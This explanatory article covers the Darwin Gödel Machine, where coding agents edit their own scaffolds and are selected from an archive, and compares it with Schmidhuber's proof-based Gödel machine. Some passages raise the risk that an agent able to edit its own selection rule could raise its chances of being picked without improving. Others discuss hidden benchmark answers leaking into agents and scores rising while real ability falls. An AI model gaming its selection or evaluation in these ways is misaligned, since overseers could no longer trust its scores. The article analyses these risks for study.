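# The Darwin Gödel Machine and archive-based evolution of self-modifying coding agents

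## What is a self-modifying coding agent?

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a program that has AI coding agents rewrite their own source code. It tests each new version on programming problems and stores the working versions in an archive, where any of them can later be picked for another rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the share of tasks its agents solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another, Polyglot.

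The team worked at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. They did not train a new AI model. The agents used existing commercial models, and only the code around those models changed.

### The model and the scaffold

A foundation model is a large neural network already trained on huge amounts of text and code. It takes in text and uses billions of fixed numbers, called weights, to produce text in response. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so it relies on a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model (many developers now say "harness"). The scaffold assembles the model's input, reads the reply, runs any command it contains, and feeds the output back in for the next step.

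Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write an agent as a pair

$$A = (\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (p, m, \mathcal{T}, g),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, which consists of prompts $p$, memory $m$, tools $\mathcal{T}$ and control logic $g$ (for instance, the rules that route or schedule the work). An agent can improve through either half of the pair. Changing $\theta$ means more training, which is slow and expensive. Changing $\Sigma$ means editing prompts and code, which is faster and easier to undo.

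$\theta$ never changes in the DGM. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite a training script to produce a new model, but they left this for later because of the computing it would require. Every gain they report must therefore come from $\Sigma$ or from luck in testing.

Results that people had already obtained by hand suggest that $\Sigma$ has enough room for large gains. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) compares scores for a single model, GPT-4, on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 easier tasks. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold that retrieved some files and pasted them into the prompt, and 28.3% with a more elaborate scaffold, CodeR. Human engineers wrote both scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't show whether an agent could find such improvements itself.

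### One task from start to finish

One small example from the DGM's task list is task 11099, from the web framework Django. Django checks new usernames against a pattern of permitted characters. A user filed an issue (a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub) saying that the pattern accepts names that end with a newline character. This happens because the pattern uses `$`, which in Python's pattern language matches at the very end of a string but also just before a final newline. A human developer fixed the bug by replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in two places in one file.

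The DGM's first agent receives one prompt, which gives the location of the repository (the folder with the project's code), the text of the issue, and a description of how to run the project's tests. It has two tools. A Bash tool runs shell commands, and an editor views, creates and overwrites files, always whole files. The scaffold prescribes no order of work; the model picks a tool at each step. A run on this issue might go like this:

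1. The model replies with a command that searches the code for "UsernameValidator". The scaffold runs it and returns the matching lines, which point to a file named `validators.py`.
2. The model calls the editor to view the file.
3. It calls the editor again with a complete new text for the file, in which two lines differ from the old one.
4. It writes a short test of its own, runs it, and stops.

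The scaffold then collects the difference between the old code and the new as a patch, a list of lines removed and lines added.

A separate grading program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent could not access. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. In this example, such a test would submit a name with a trailing newline and check that Django rejects it. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the fix, and they catch damage to unrelated parts of the project. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but fails a PASS_TO_PASS test gets no credit.

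### When the repository is the agent's own

The scaffold that did this work is itself a small Python repository. Its main file, `coding_agent.py`, contains a function that starts work on a task. A `tools` folder holds the code for the Bash tool and the editor, and other folders hold prompts and helper functions.

The DGM can also point the agent at the folder containing its own code instead of Django's. The prompt then contains a request such as "let the editor display a chosen range of lines" instead of a complaint about usernames. The agent uses the same two tools to search, view, edit and test the code, and again produces a patch. Applying that patch to a copy of the agent's code creates a new agent, which completes one self-modification. The same program can therefore do coding tasks and modify its own code, whereas some earlier systems needed a separate, fixed program to write the agents.

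"Self" here refers only to the agent's scaffold, which the agent can edit. It does not edit the model's weights or the outer program that picks agents, tests them and maintains the archive.

### The two benchmarks

SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-benchVerified, tests models on tasks drawn from the public history of software projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 2,294 that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, that included changes to the tests, and that made at least one failing test pass. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has about 3,000 files, and the human fix changes 33 lines. Much of the difficulty lies in finding those lines. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

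Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. One task was based on an issue about a setting in the scikit-learn library that had no effect. To pass, a patch had to produce, word for word, a deprecation warning that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder. These are fairly easy, since the developers estimated that fewer than one in ten would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

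SWE-bench Verified has become a less reliable measure of coding ability since the DGM's runs. By February 2026 the best systems solved 80.9% of it, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It also found that newer models had memorised some of the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reproduced the issue and the exact fix for the Django username task when given little more than the task's number.

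Memorisation probably matters less for the DGM than for a ranking of models. Parent and child call the same model, so both can benefit from whatever it has memorised. Memorisation could explain a rise in score only if the new scaffold led the model to recall more. The models that OpenAI probed are also newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the DGM's agents used on this benchmark, although Zhang and colleagues thought it likely that SWE-bench was in the training data of foundation models.

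Even where the tests are sound, passing them doesn't show that a patch is good enough to merge. The evaluation organisation METR had software maintainers review AI-written patches that had passed the automatic grader, and they would not have merged many of them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The grader seems to reject valid patches less often. METR found one such case in a small check of 27 issues. This is less at odds with OpenAI's 59.4% than it may appear, because OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests would be more common.

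Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes the Polyglot benchmark as 225 of the hardest exercises from Exercism, a website for learning to program, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. One exercise on the DGM's list, in both Java and Rust, is to keep score in a game of bowling. Each task comes with instructions and starter files. The solution must keep the existing function names, use only standard libraries and pass unit tests. The agent mostly writes one file from scratch, with little of the searching through thousands of files that SWE-bench requires. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because it is less well known, and so less likely to be in a model's training data.

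The developer of Aider, an open-source coding assistant, built Polyglot's public leaderboard to give models two attempts at each exercise. If the first attempt fails, the model sees the test errors and tries again. The main score, pass@2, is the share of exercises solved within two attempts. (Elsewhere, pass@2 often means two independent tries with no feedback in between.) The DGM's figures are pass@1, meaning the agent submits once without seeing the results of the official tests, so its 30.7% can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's scores. Zhang and colleagues preferred pass@1 because programmers working on real problems seldom have the official tests.

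### Parents, children and the archive

When an agent edits a copy of its own code, the original agent is the parent and the edited copy is the child. A parent can have many children, but each child has only one parent, so the agents in a run form a tree.

Here is a small tree with invented scores. Agent 0, the starting agent, solves 20% of the test tasks. It has three children: agent 1, which solves 26%; agent 2, which solves 17%; and a third whose new code crashes on startup. A child is viable if it still runs and can still edit code. The third child is not viable, so the program discards it, and the archive now holds agents 0, 1 and 2. Agent 1 then produces agent 3, which solves 25%. Agent 2, which scored lower than its parent, produces agent 4, which solves 34%.

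Agent 4's lineage is 0, 2, 4, the chain that leads to it from the starting agent. An agent's clade is the agent and all its descendants, so agent 2's clade is {2, 4} and agent 0's clade is the whole tree.

Greedy search, or hill-climbing, always modifies the best-scoring agent found so far. Here, it would move from agent 0 to agent 1 and produce agent 3, which scores no higher. It would then keep modifying agent 1 until a child beat 26%. Agent 2 would never become a parent, so agent 4 would never exist. The DGM instead gives every agent in the archive some chance of selection, unless its score is already perfect. The chance is greater for agents with high scores and for agents with few children. Zhang and colleagues call this open-ended exploration. An agent like agent 2, which has a modest score but better descendants, is a stepping stone.

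These scores favor the archive. We could just as easily draw a tree in which every descendant of agent 2 scores 15% and the money spent testing that branch is wasted. It takes experiments to find out which kind of tree real coding agents produce.

### The assumption that holds it together

The DGM favours parents with high benchmark scores, but it needs parents that are good at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that a higher score on coding benchmarks indicates better coding ability, and hence a better ability to self-modify. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account for general readers, instead presents this link as a finding.

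The argument for the assumption is that self-modification is a coding task, done with the same tools in the same kind of repository, so an agent that edits Django's files badly will also edit its own badly. But a SWE-bench issue describes one fault, and tests show whether the agent has fixed it. A change to a scaffold has to help on many problems that the agent isn't working on at the time, and no ready-made test exists for that. In the DGM, the agent also does only part of the self-modification. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a failed task and writes the request that the agent then carries out, and o1 stays the same as the scaffolds improve.

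Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison that can test this assumption, in which a fixed editor (the first agent, never updated) edits the code of every later agent. If agents with higher scores are better editors, a run in which agents edit themselves should score higher than the run with the fixed editor, and the gap should widen as scores rise. Another test, which needs no extra run, is whether the high-scoring parents in a finished archive had better children than the mediocre ones.

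## How does the Darwin Gödel Machine differ from a proof-based Gödel machine?

The DGM assumes that agents with higher benchmark scores are also better at rewriting agents. The Gödel machine, which gave the DGM part of its name, does not need this assumption. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is worth making, taking into account its effects on all later rewrites. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber's paper contains theorems but no experiments.

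### How a Gödel machine works

The machine is a computer with a single life, which runs from time step 1 to a last step $T$ and never restarts. Its memory $s$ holds a program $p$ with two parts. One part acts in the environment, and it can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other part is a proof searcher. Some of the inputs from the environment count as rewards, and the machine's goal (its utility function $u$) is usually the expected sum of all rewards still to come:

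$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, $Env$ is the state of the environment, and $E_\mu$ is the average over the environment's possible responses, weighted by their probability.

While the first part earns rewards, the searcher goes through pairs that consist of a candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*, and a proof about it:

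1. The searcher runs a short program that writes a proof line by line. It can add a line only by copying an axiom, by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or by recording what a stretch of memory currently contains, so an invalid step can't get in.
2. A checking routine compares the last line with a fixed pattern, the target theorem. The theorem names a moment $t_1$ for the switch, and the routine makes sure that this moment has not yet passed.
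3. If both checks succeed, the routine changes a single bit, *switchbit*, from 0 to 1. It then hands control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite all of $p$, including the proof searcher.

The target theorem compares the two values of that bit:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same memory, but with this bit set as shown". The left side is the expected future reward if the machine makes the rewrite at $t_1$. The right side is the expected future reward if the old program keeps searching for other rewrites. A proof only has to establish which side is larger, without computing either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes almost no time to install. It may be easy to prove that such a rewrite increases the expected reward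 over a long life, whatever the exact rewards are.

Such a proof needs axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what resources actions use, which inputs count as rewards, how the environment may react, what the memory held at the start (including $p$ itself), and what the utility function is. It also needs the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. A program can contain a full description of itself by using the same technique as programs that print their own text.

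### Why Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal

A proof-based Gödel machine makes the first rewrite that it can prove is better than making no rewrite. This rule is less greedy than it looks, because making no rewrite lets the search continue, and the proof must account for anything the search might still find.

Suppose rewrite A would bring 110 units of future reward, and the old program would bring 100 if it never changed again. Suppose also that the searcher would soon find rewrite B, worth 150, if A didn't run, and that A would destroy the means of finding B. Leaving the bit at 0 is then worth nearly 150, which is more than A's 110, so the target theorem for A is false. A machine with true axioms can't prove it, so A never runs. If A left the search for B intact, A's side of the inequality would include B's reward as well, and the theorem could be true.

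Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rests on the fact that starting an accepted rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another. The same reasoning covers changes to how the machine makes changes, because a rewrite's utility includes everything that follows from it. It also rules out replacing the goal with an easier one, since the machine may change its utility function only if it can prove that the change is good by the current one.

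A rewrite is "globally optimal" only in comparison with what this particular searcher would find later, given its axioms and utility function. If the searcher is so poor that it would never find a better rewrite, the current one counts as optimal even though a better one exists. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, and its guarantee holds in the real world only if they are also true of the actual hardware and environment.

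### Improvements that no proof reaches

Schmidhuber concedes that the proof-based Gödel machine has several limits. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that has computable axioms and includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must miss some helpful rewrites. A machine with limited time and memory will miss more, because some proofs are too long for it to find. One can even construct environments in which the machine never proves a target theorem and so never replaces its initial program.

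*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proof-checking gate misses infinitely many true improvements. It uses a toy score that gives a program 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Proving that a new program is better requires proving that the old one scores 0. The old program may score 0 because it runs forever, and no amount of running it can establish that. Proofs settle some of these cases, but no fixed proof system settles them all.

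Moser and colleagues also prove that giving up proofs would not produce a perfect gate. For any automatic gate that always reaches a decision, a candidate program can run the gate on itself, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Either decision is wrong, so no such gate can accept every true improvement and nothing else. This is a worst-case result about all possible programs, so a gate could still work well on the programs people care about.

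Schmidhuber isn't troubled by the limits of proof because he thinks humans can't do much either where no proof exists. This seems to dismiss the problem too easily, since programmers make changes every day that nobody could prove beneficial, and many of them help. A Gödel machine could still prove that a change with an uncertain outcome is worth making, because its target theorem concerns expected reward, but only if its axioms supply the probabilities. Nobody knows how to write such axioms for agents built on large models.

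### The trouble with proving things about a coding agent

Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a tool, such as code search or a test runner, to a coding agent. The effect depends on how the model was trained and on the task, even though the benefit seems obvious. A testing tool made for one kind of project may confuse the agent when it works on another.

A proof that an agent would benefit from a tool that displays a chosen range of lines would need hardware axioms that cover the foundation model, since the model decides whether to call the tool and what to do with the result. The DGM's agents call commercial models over the internet and have no access to their weights. Even with the weights, a direct proof would have to work through billions of arithmetic operations for each word of output, for every issue that a user might file, which amounts to running the model. A shorter proof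 would need a general law about how models respond to new tools. One could add such a law as an axiom, such as "finer file viewing helps on 70% of tasks", but the number would come from testing, so the proof would be no more reliable than the test.

The proof search is also slow. Schmidhuber's default searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share. If some program $w$ can produce the needed proof in $f$ steps, the searcher takes on the order of $f/P(w)$ steps, where $P(w)$ is the share that $w$ receives. That share halves with every extra bit of length, so a 100-bit program is slowed by a factor of about $10^{30}$. This obstacle may be the easier one to remove, because the optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher, including a much better AI prover, though that prover would still need true axioms to start from.

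### What the DGM gains and loses

#### Many trials instead of one life

Schmidhuber had a practical reason to prefer proofs to tests. To measure how much reward a program earns over a lifetime, a machine with one life would have to run the program for that whole life, so it could test only one.

A coding agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) doesn't have this problem. The DGM can give an agent the Django username task, discard the changed files, and give the next agent the same task in a fresh copy. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which describes a successor to the DGM, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that trials are repeatable and that only the final agent's performance counts. They prove that in this setting, if proofs use none of the budget and each self-modification uses one unit, perfect knowledge of how good an agent's descendants will become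 is enough to imitate a Gödel machine.

Being able to test changes is a large gain, but it requires repeatable trials, so the DGM's scores cover only tasks that someone can reset. The scores also leave out the time spent searching. A Gödel machine weighs each step of proof search against the reward it could have earned in that time, whereas the researchers set the length of a DGM run at 80 iterations.

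#### A test instead of a proof

A proof-based Gödel machine can also learn from experience. It can use its observations as lines in a proof, and it can prove that an experiment is worth the resources it is expected to use. But it can adopt a rewrite because of good results only if its axioms connect those results to future reward.

The DGM needs no such axioms. Every viable child enters its archive, even one that scores lower than its parent. This rule is more permissive than Zhang and colleagues' summary suggests, which says that the DGM replaces the proof with empirical evidence that a new version performs better. It also means that the DGM never makes the kind of decision that the target theorem governs, in which the machine gives up its old code for good.

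This lets the DGM benefit from useful changes that nobody could prove useful, but it removes the link to the real goal. A Gödel machine's proof is about $u$ itself, while a benchmark score is only a proxy for what people want. Moser and colleagues construct a case in which every update raises the score but reduces the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time. The first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to meet the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task and breaks it on another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, and the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. This involves no cheating, and a gate that checked the measured score perfectly would have accepted every update. The construction is artificial and doesn't show how often real agents drift like this, but the DGM also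 runs its agents under time limits, so its scores would not reveal a loss of this kind. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-testing with a larger time budget.

#### An archive instead of one current program

A Gödel machine keeps one program and doesn't need to return to earlier versions, since it has already compared each rewrite with the alternatives. The DGM can't make that comparison, so it relies on test results, and its search can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score although a much better design exists further away. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping an archive of earlier agents, from which the search can branch to escape the local optimum.

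The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber's group worked with in the 1990s, is an alternative to an archive. It also judged self-modifications by their results, but within a single agent's lifetime. From time to time it checked whether reward had come in faster since each surviving change, and it undid the changes that failed the check. It had to store only what it needed to undo changes. The DGM can also return to a version that looked like a failure, but it spreads a limited number of modifications over many branches, most of which may produce no improvement.

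#### A fixed outer loop instead of rewritable search code

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the rules of the Gödel machine, which let a rewrite change everything in memory except the clock and the inputs from the environment. The machine can therefore rewrite its axioms and its searcher, so it can improve a poor method of finding improvements.

A DGM agent can rewrite its scaffold but not the outer loop, which includes the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues left making the loop editable for future work, and some later systems do make parts of it editable. A bad selection rule stays in place for the whole run, but a fixed rule makes runs easier to compare and may also be prudent. A Gödel machine can leave its own goal open to rewriting because every change requires a proof. The DGM checks changes only with a test score, so an agent that could edit the selection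 rule might make itself more likely to be picked without coding any better.

#### An estimate instead of a guarantee

If a Gödel machine's axioms are true, any rewrite it accepts is worth making in expectation. The DGM instead scores an agent by the percentage of a few dozen tasks it solves, and the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

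Picking the best of many agents makes this worse. If 80 agents all had that same 40% chance, we would expect the luckiest to score around 55%. This overstates the danger for the DGM, because some tasks are nearly always solved and others almost never, which leaves less room for luck. The DGM also re-tests its most promising agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks. But the problem applies to self-improving agents in general. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a gain on held-out tests is not enough when an agent can keep enlarging the set of designs it could become, unless that set stays small relative to the available data.

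*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires a statistical certificate for each modification, which is a standard between a proof and a raw score. It separates the search for candidates from the tests that confirm them, and it limits the risk of wrong acceptances over the whole run, dividing that limit among the individual decisions. The certificate covers only the chosen evaluation objective, so the gap between a benchmark and the real goal remains. Stricter certificates also mean more testing and more good changes rejected, which is a milder form of the proof-based Gödel machine's problem.

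### Is the name earned?

Zhang and colleagues describe the DGM as an attempt to realise the dream of a Gödel machine, and say that it "relaxes" the demand for proof. Sakana AI presents it to general readers as a more feasible alternative. *Gödel Forest* (2026), by other researchers, extends the name to a category of "empirical Gödel machines", which rewrite agent programs based on observed results.

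Dropping the proof requirement is a bigger change than the word "relaxes" suggests. The proof made the original design optimal and made it safe to leave every part of the code open to rewriting. Without it, the design is just a program that edits its own code, an idea older than the Gödel machine.

Schmidhuber's own history of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), supports this reading. It begins with his diploma thesis, which applied genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs by variation and selection) to itself to evolve better ways of evolving programs. It then covers the self-modifying learners of 1994, which had one uninterrupted life, and presents the 2003 Gödel machine as the mathematically optimal version. The 1987 work looks closest to the DGM, which also creates variants of programs and selects among them by results.

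The same account defines "true" recursive self-improvement. The initial learning algorithm must be written in a universal programming language, it must be able to change its own code in any computable way, and a surrounding framework must ensure that only useful changes survive. The DGM partly meets this definition. The agent can rewrite its scaffold freely, but much of the learning algorithm lies outside the scaffold, in the model's weights and the outer loop. The archive also keeps changes that are not useful, as long as they leave the agent running.

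Schmidhuber is arguing for the priority of his own work in this account, so he is not a neutral historian. He also has a tie to Sakana AI, one of the DGM's developers. The company's *The Next Frontier* (2026) announced in September that he was joining as Chief Scientific Advisor, and credited his 1987 thesis with directly shaping the DGM. Zhang and colleagues cite the thesis as one of several early proposals for self-improvement, but they stress the influence of the Gödel machine, Darwinian evolution and research on open-ended search.

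Schmidhuber's 2003 paper distinguishes Gödel machines from methods such as the success-story algorithm and the 1987 evolutionary method, which measure the usefulness of changes by experience and don't necessarily favour provably optimal ones. The DGM belongs with these methods because it also judges changes by experience. Schmidhuber adds that any of the earlier methods could supply a Gödel machine's starting program, which acts in the world until the proof searcher proves that something else would do better.

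## How does a Darwin Gödel Machine run work, step by step?

A DGM run repeats one loop, and each pass through the loop tries to produce one new agent. A script outside the agents, which the published code of Zhang and colleagues calls `DGM_outer.py`, controls the loop. In outline it does this:

```
archive = {first agent, with its test results}
repeat 80 times:
    parent  = draw one agent from the archive
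    topic   = pick one of the parent's failed tasks, or a preset goal
    request = o1 describes one improvement that fits the topic
    child   = parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code
    score   = test the child on benchmark tasks
    if the child still runs and can still edit code:
        add the child and its score to the archive
```

The SWE-bench run does two iterations at a time and the Polyglot run does four. Children made in the same batch can't be each other's parents, because none of them has a score when the script draws the parents. A lineage can therefore be at most about 40 generations long on SWE-bench and about 20 on Polyglot.

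### The first agent

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the first agent simple so that later improvements would be easy to see. The editor, the more limited of its two tools, handles only whole files and cuts off overly long output. To change one line in a 2,000-line file, the model has to write out all 2,000 lines again, and any mistake in the other 1,999 becomes part of the patch. The model can avoid this by making the change with a shell command.

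The scaffold doesn't check whether the model has changed any file, so an agent can finish a task and submit an empty patch. The first agent is so basic that some improvements are fairly obvious, and a more polished one would probably have gained less.

In both runs, self-modification uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). For the tests, the agents use the same model on SWE-bench but OpenAI's o3-mini on Polyglot. This makes test scores a less reliable guide to self-modification skill in the Polyglot run, because they measure how well a scaffold works with o3-mini, while the next edit depends on how well it works with Claude.

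### Drawing a parent

The script gives each agent $i$ in the archive a weight $w_i$, based on its score $\alpha_i$ (the share of its test tasks that it solved) and its number of viable children $n_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma\big(10\,(\alpha_i - 0.5)\big)}{1 + n_i}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and equals one half when the score is 0.5. Dividing by $1 + n_i$ lowers the weight of agents that already have children, and dividing by the sum of all weights turns the weights into probabilities $p_i$.

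Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Viable children | Sigmoid | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 24% |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 65% |

B has the best score, but C is more than twice as likely to become the next parent because it has no children yet. Selection shifts quickly to new agents with good scores. If the script draws C and C's child, D, scores 0.45, then C's weight halves, D enters with a weight of 0.378, and the probabilities become 7% for A, 15% for B, 20% for C and 57% for D.

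Zhang and colleagues describe the chance of selection as roughly proportional to the score. The formula is much steeper than that below 0.5, and every agent in the SWE-bench run scored in that range until the best one reached 0.5. If neither has children, an agent at 0.5 is more than ten times as likely to become a parent as an agent at 0.2, although its score is only two and a half times as high. The agent at 0.5 would need ten viable children before its weight fell below that of the childless agent at 0.2. So weak agents stay available in the archive but don't become parents very often. Well above 0.5 the sigmoid flattens out, and an agent at 0.8 would be almost as likely to be selected as one at 0.9 with the same number of children.

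The steepness also magnifies the effect of luck. Some agents are scored on only ten tasks, so one extra success can raise an agent's score from 0.4 to 0.5 and nearly double its weight.

Only viable children count in $n_i$, so a parent whose edits keep producing broken agents keeps its full weight, and the script may keep selecting it. The formula also excludes how well the viable children perform. B's probability would be 24% whether all four of its children beat it or none did. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor, instead chooses parents by their descendants' results.

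### Picking a topic

Once the script has a parent, it needs something for that parent to improve. The rules for this step differ between the two benchmarks, and Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, sets them out as part of an analysis of the public run logs. On Polyglot, the topic is always a task that the parent failed, drawn at random. On SWE-bench, the script first considers three goals that the designers wrote in advance:

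1. If at least 10% of the parent's tasks ended with an empty patch, the script picks the goal "solve empty patches" with probability 0.25.
2. If it hasn't picked that goal, it picks "solve stochasticity" with probability 0.25. Stochasticity here means the randomness in an agent's results from one attempt to the next.
3. If it still has no topic, and the parent ran into the context limit on a task it failed, the script picks "solve context length" with probability 0.25. The context limit is the largest amount of text that the model can take in at once.
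4. Otherwise it draws one of the parent's failed tasks, each with the same probability.

The chance of each topic therefore depends on the parent's record:

| Parent's record | Empty patches | Stochasticity | Context length | A failed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Context limit only | 0% | 25% | 19% | 56% |
| Many empty patches only | 25% | 19% | 0% | 56% |
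| Both problems | 25% | 19% | 14% | 42% |

A failed task is the most common single topic in every row, but for a parent with both problems, the designers' goals combined are more likely than a failed task.

These goals draw on what the designers already knew about how coding agents go wrong, which is easy to overlook when the DGM is described, as it usually is, as an agent that studies its own failures and works out what to fix. One change in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent checks whether a patch is empty or touches only test files, and if so restarts the task, up to three attempts in all. This change looks very much like a response to the first goal. If it was, the agent wrote the code to fix a problem that people had already diagnosed.

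### Diagnosis by o1

When the topic is a failed task, o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gets the parent's log and submitted patch, the issue text, and the hidden test results. o1's instructions are to summarise what the agent did, list possible improvements, choose one, suggest how to build it, and describe it as a GitHub issue, which becomes the request.

The prompt also tells o1 that the improvement should not be specific to the issue in front of it. In the Django username task, the useful lesson for the scaffold is not that `\Z` was the right ending for the pattern. It might be that the agent never tried an input with a trailing newline, and so should write tests for unusual inputs before it stops. Many failures can lead to the same general advice. Early in the SWE-bench run, Rong He reports, three failures in two different repositories all produced a request to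 let the editor change a range of lines. (Whether the choice of failure steers the edit at all is a separate question, which the logs can also help to answer.)

The main text of *Darwin Gödel Machine* gives a slightly different account, in which each parent analyses its own logs and proposes the next feature, but the appendix shows that o1 does this. Less of the loop is therefore self-improvement than the main text suggests. Deciding what to change may be the hardest part of improving a scaffold, and the agents get no better at it during a run, because o1 does it for them.

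### The parent edits its own code

The parent's code has a command-line option, `--self_improve`, for work on its own repository. Otherwise, the parent uses the tools and workflow it has at that point in its lineage. An agent with a better editor therefore uses it to edit its own code. This is the only step in the loop where earlier improvements can help the agent make later ones.

Claude receives the request and the code but not the failed task, so its only information about the failure comes from o1's summary.

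One published patch from the best SWE-bench agent's lineage shows what this step produces. The parent added an optional `view_range` setting to the editor and wrote a function that reads only the chosen lines. It also updated the description of the editor that the scaffold gives to the model, so that the model could use the new setting, and wrote a test file that includes a range that ends before it starts. The editor could still only overwrite whole files. A later agent in the same lineage removed the overwrite command and added one that replaces an exact piece of text.

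Each patch modifies the code left by the previous patch in the lineage. Researchers can rebuild any agent by applying the patches in its lineage, in order, to the first agent's repository. The archive therefore takes little storage, and researchers can read every change afterwards.

### Testing and entry to the archive

The script then gives the child ten benchmark tasks, mainly to find out whether it is viable. Only children that do well enough get more tasks. An agent that has broken its own editor, for example, fails this check because it can't fix bugs in Django or produce children.

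Self-modification often breaks an agent. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents, or about 41 out of 80, could still edit code. (Rong He counted 49% from the logs.) The rest each used up an iteration and were logged but not added to the archive, so the final archive holds roughly half as many agents as the run had iterations.

The script adds every viable child and its test results to the archive, whatever the child's score, and never removes an agent. It also adds one to the parent's count of viable children, then draws the next parents from the enlarged archive.

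### Can the hidden tests leak into the agents?

The agents can't access the tests that grade them, but o1 reads the results of those tests when it diagnoses a failure, and the child may be evaluated on the same task. Information about the tests could therefore pass through o1's request into the child's code.

In the Django case, o1 could propose adding a rule to the agent's prompt that username patterns should end in `\Z`. The child might then solve the task without being any better at programming. The instruction to keep proposals general is meant to prevent this, but o1 may not always follow it.

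Zhang and colleagues answer this objection by inspecting the changes by hand and testing whether the gains carry over to tasks from outside the run. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The SWE-bench tests could not have revealed the answers to those exercises. The gain was much smaller in the other direction. The best agent from the Polyglot run solved 24.5% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

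The first reply is good enough against crude leaks, since a reader would notice a line about Django usernames in a coding agent's prompt. The second shows that much of what the SWE-bench run found is useful elsewhere, but not that all of the gain on SWE-bench was achieved without leaked information.

If answers leaked, a child should do unusually well on the task that o1 had just diagnosed. Rong He checked this directly in the logs. In the SWE-bench run, 23 children were tested on that task, and none solved it. If they had fixed it as often as they fixed their parents' other failures, about three would have solved it. On Polyglot, 6 of 53 children solved it, compared with about 7 expected. These numbers are small, but they make it unlikely that o1 was passing on solutions.

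Hidden test results may still leak conventions of the benchmark, such as the error message format its tests expect, and a general-sounding request could build those conventions into the scaffold. Each diagnosis starts afresh, so o1 can't carry these conventions from one to the next, but they could still accumulate in the archive because higher-scoring agents are chosen as parents more often, whatever the reason for their scores.

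People who build coding assistants by hand also study failed benchmark tasks, including the tests, to decide what to fix next. This is normal as long as they report the final score on different tasks. The DGM's SWE-bench score doesn't meet this condition, because it includes tasks that could be diagnosed during the run. The Polyglot score of 30.7%, more than twice the first agent's, comes much closer to meeting it. That score covers all 225 exercises, and the run used at most about 60, so o1 can't have read the test results for most of the exercises.

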